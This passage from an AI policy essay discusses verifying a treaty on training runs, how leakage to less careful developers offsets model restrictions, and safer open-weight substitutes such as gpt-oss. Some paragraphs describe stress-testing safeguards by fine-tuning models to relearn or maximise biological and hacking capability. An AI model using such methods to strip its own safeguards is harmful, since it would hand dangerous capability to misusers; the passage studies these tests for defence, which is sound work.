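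A treaty on the pace of development would need a way to detect cheating. Large training runs are easier to detect than most software because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity at one site or a few linked sites. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are doing. They would have more trouble detecting better training methods, which need no new buildings, and chips that a government had hidden in advance. Amodei's alternative was an agreement limited enough that cheating would not be militarily fatal. If the United States and a rival agreed to stop for three months and then decide again, a rival that secretly kept working at its usual speed would gain three months. The United States would still be ahead if it had started with a seven-month lead, but not with a two-month lead. Short agreements are therefore easier to sign while the lead is long, though they also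 provide less time.

### Giving displaced users somewhere safer to go

Cautious developers can also accept that some users will leave, and try to influence where they go. An open-weight model with good safeguards would give people who need to run their own copy an alternative to models from less careful developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has attracted far more downloads than any other open model of its size.

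In the earlier example with a leakage rate of 0.5 and a hazard ratio of 3, λρ was 1.5 and the restriction did more harm than good. If half of those who leave choose a safer open model instead, with a hazard ratio of 1.2, the total becomes

(0.25 × 3) + (0.25 × 1.2) = 1.05,

and the restriction almost breaks even. But a good free model may also attract people who would otherwise have given up. If it draws in another tenth of the removed activity, the total rises to 1.17. The substitute still helps, though less than it first appears to.

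How low the hazard ratio can go depends on whether safeguards keep working once users have the model on their own computers. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer than training a model to refuse, and it has done well in one test. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered out text related to biological threats before training a model. The model resisted attempts to teach it the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. However, it could use the same information when someone supplied it in a question. Filtering is also harder for hacking, because the dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming.

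Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it did only slightly better than open models that were already available. This is a sensible test for a substitute because it measures how dangerous a determined user could make the model, rather than how the model behaves on release. But it also compares the model with rivals, as Google does, so it becomes easier to pass each time a less careful developer publishes a stronger model.

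Safer substitutes mainly help honest users. A business that wants to keep its data private will often be content with a well-protected open model, which carries less risk of hijacked agents than a less protected one. A criminal has no reason to choose the well-protected model over one that complies. Developers who are behind can also study an open model's weights and build on them. For defenders such as Hugging Face, a programme that gives trusted users fuller access to a closed model avoids both problems because the model stays under the developer's control, but it works only for users the developer can identify in time.
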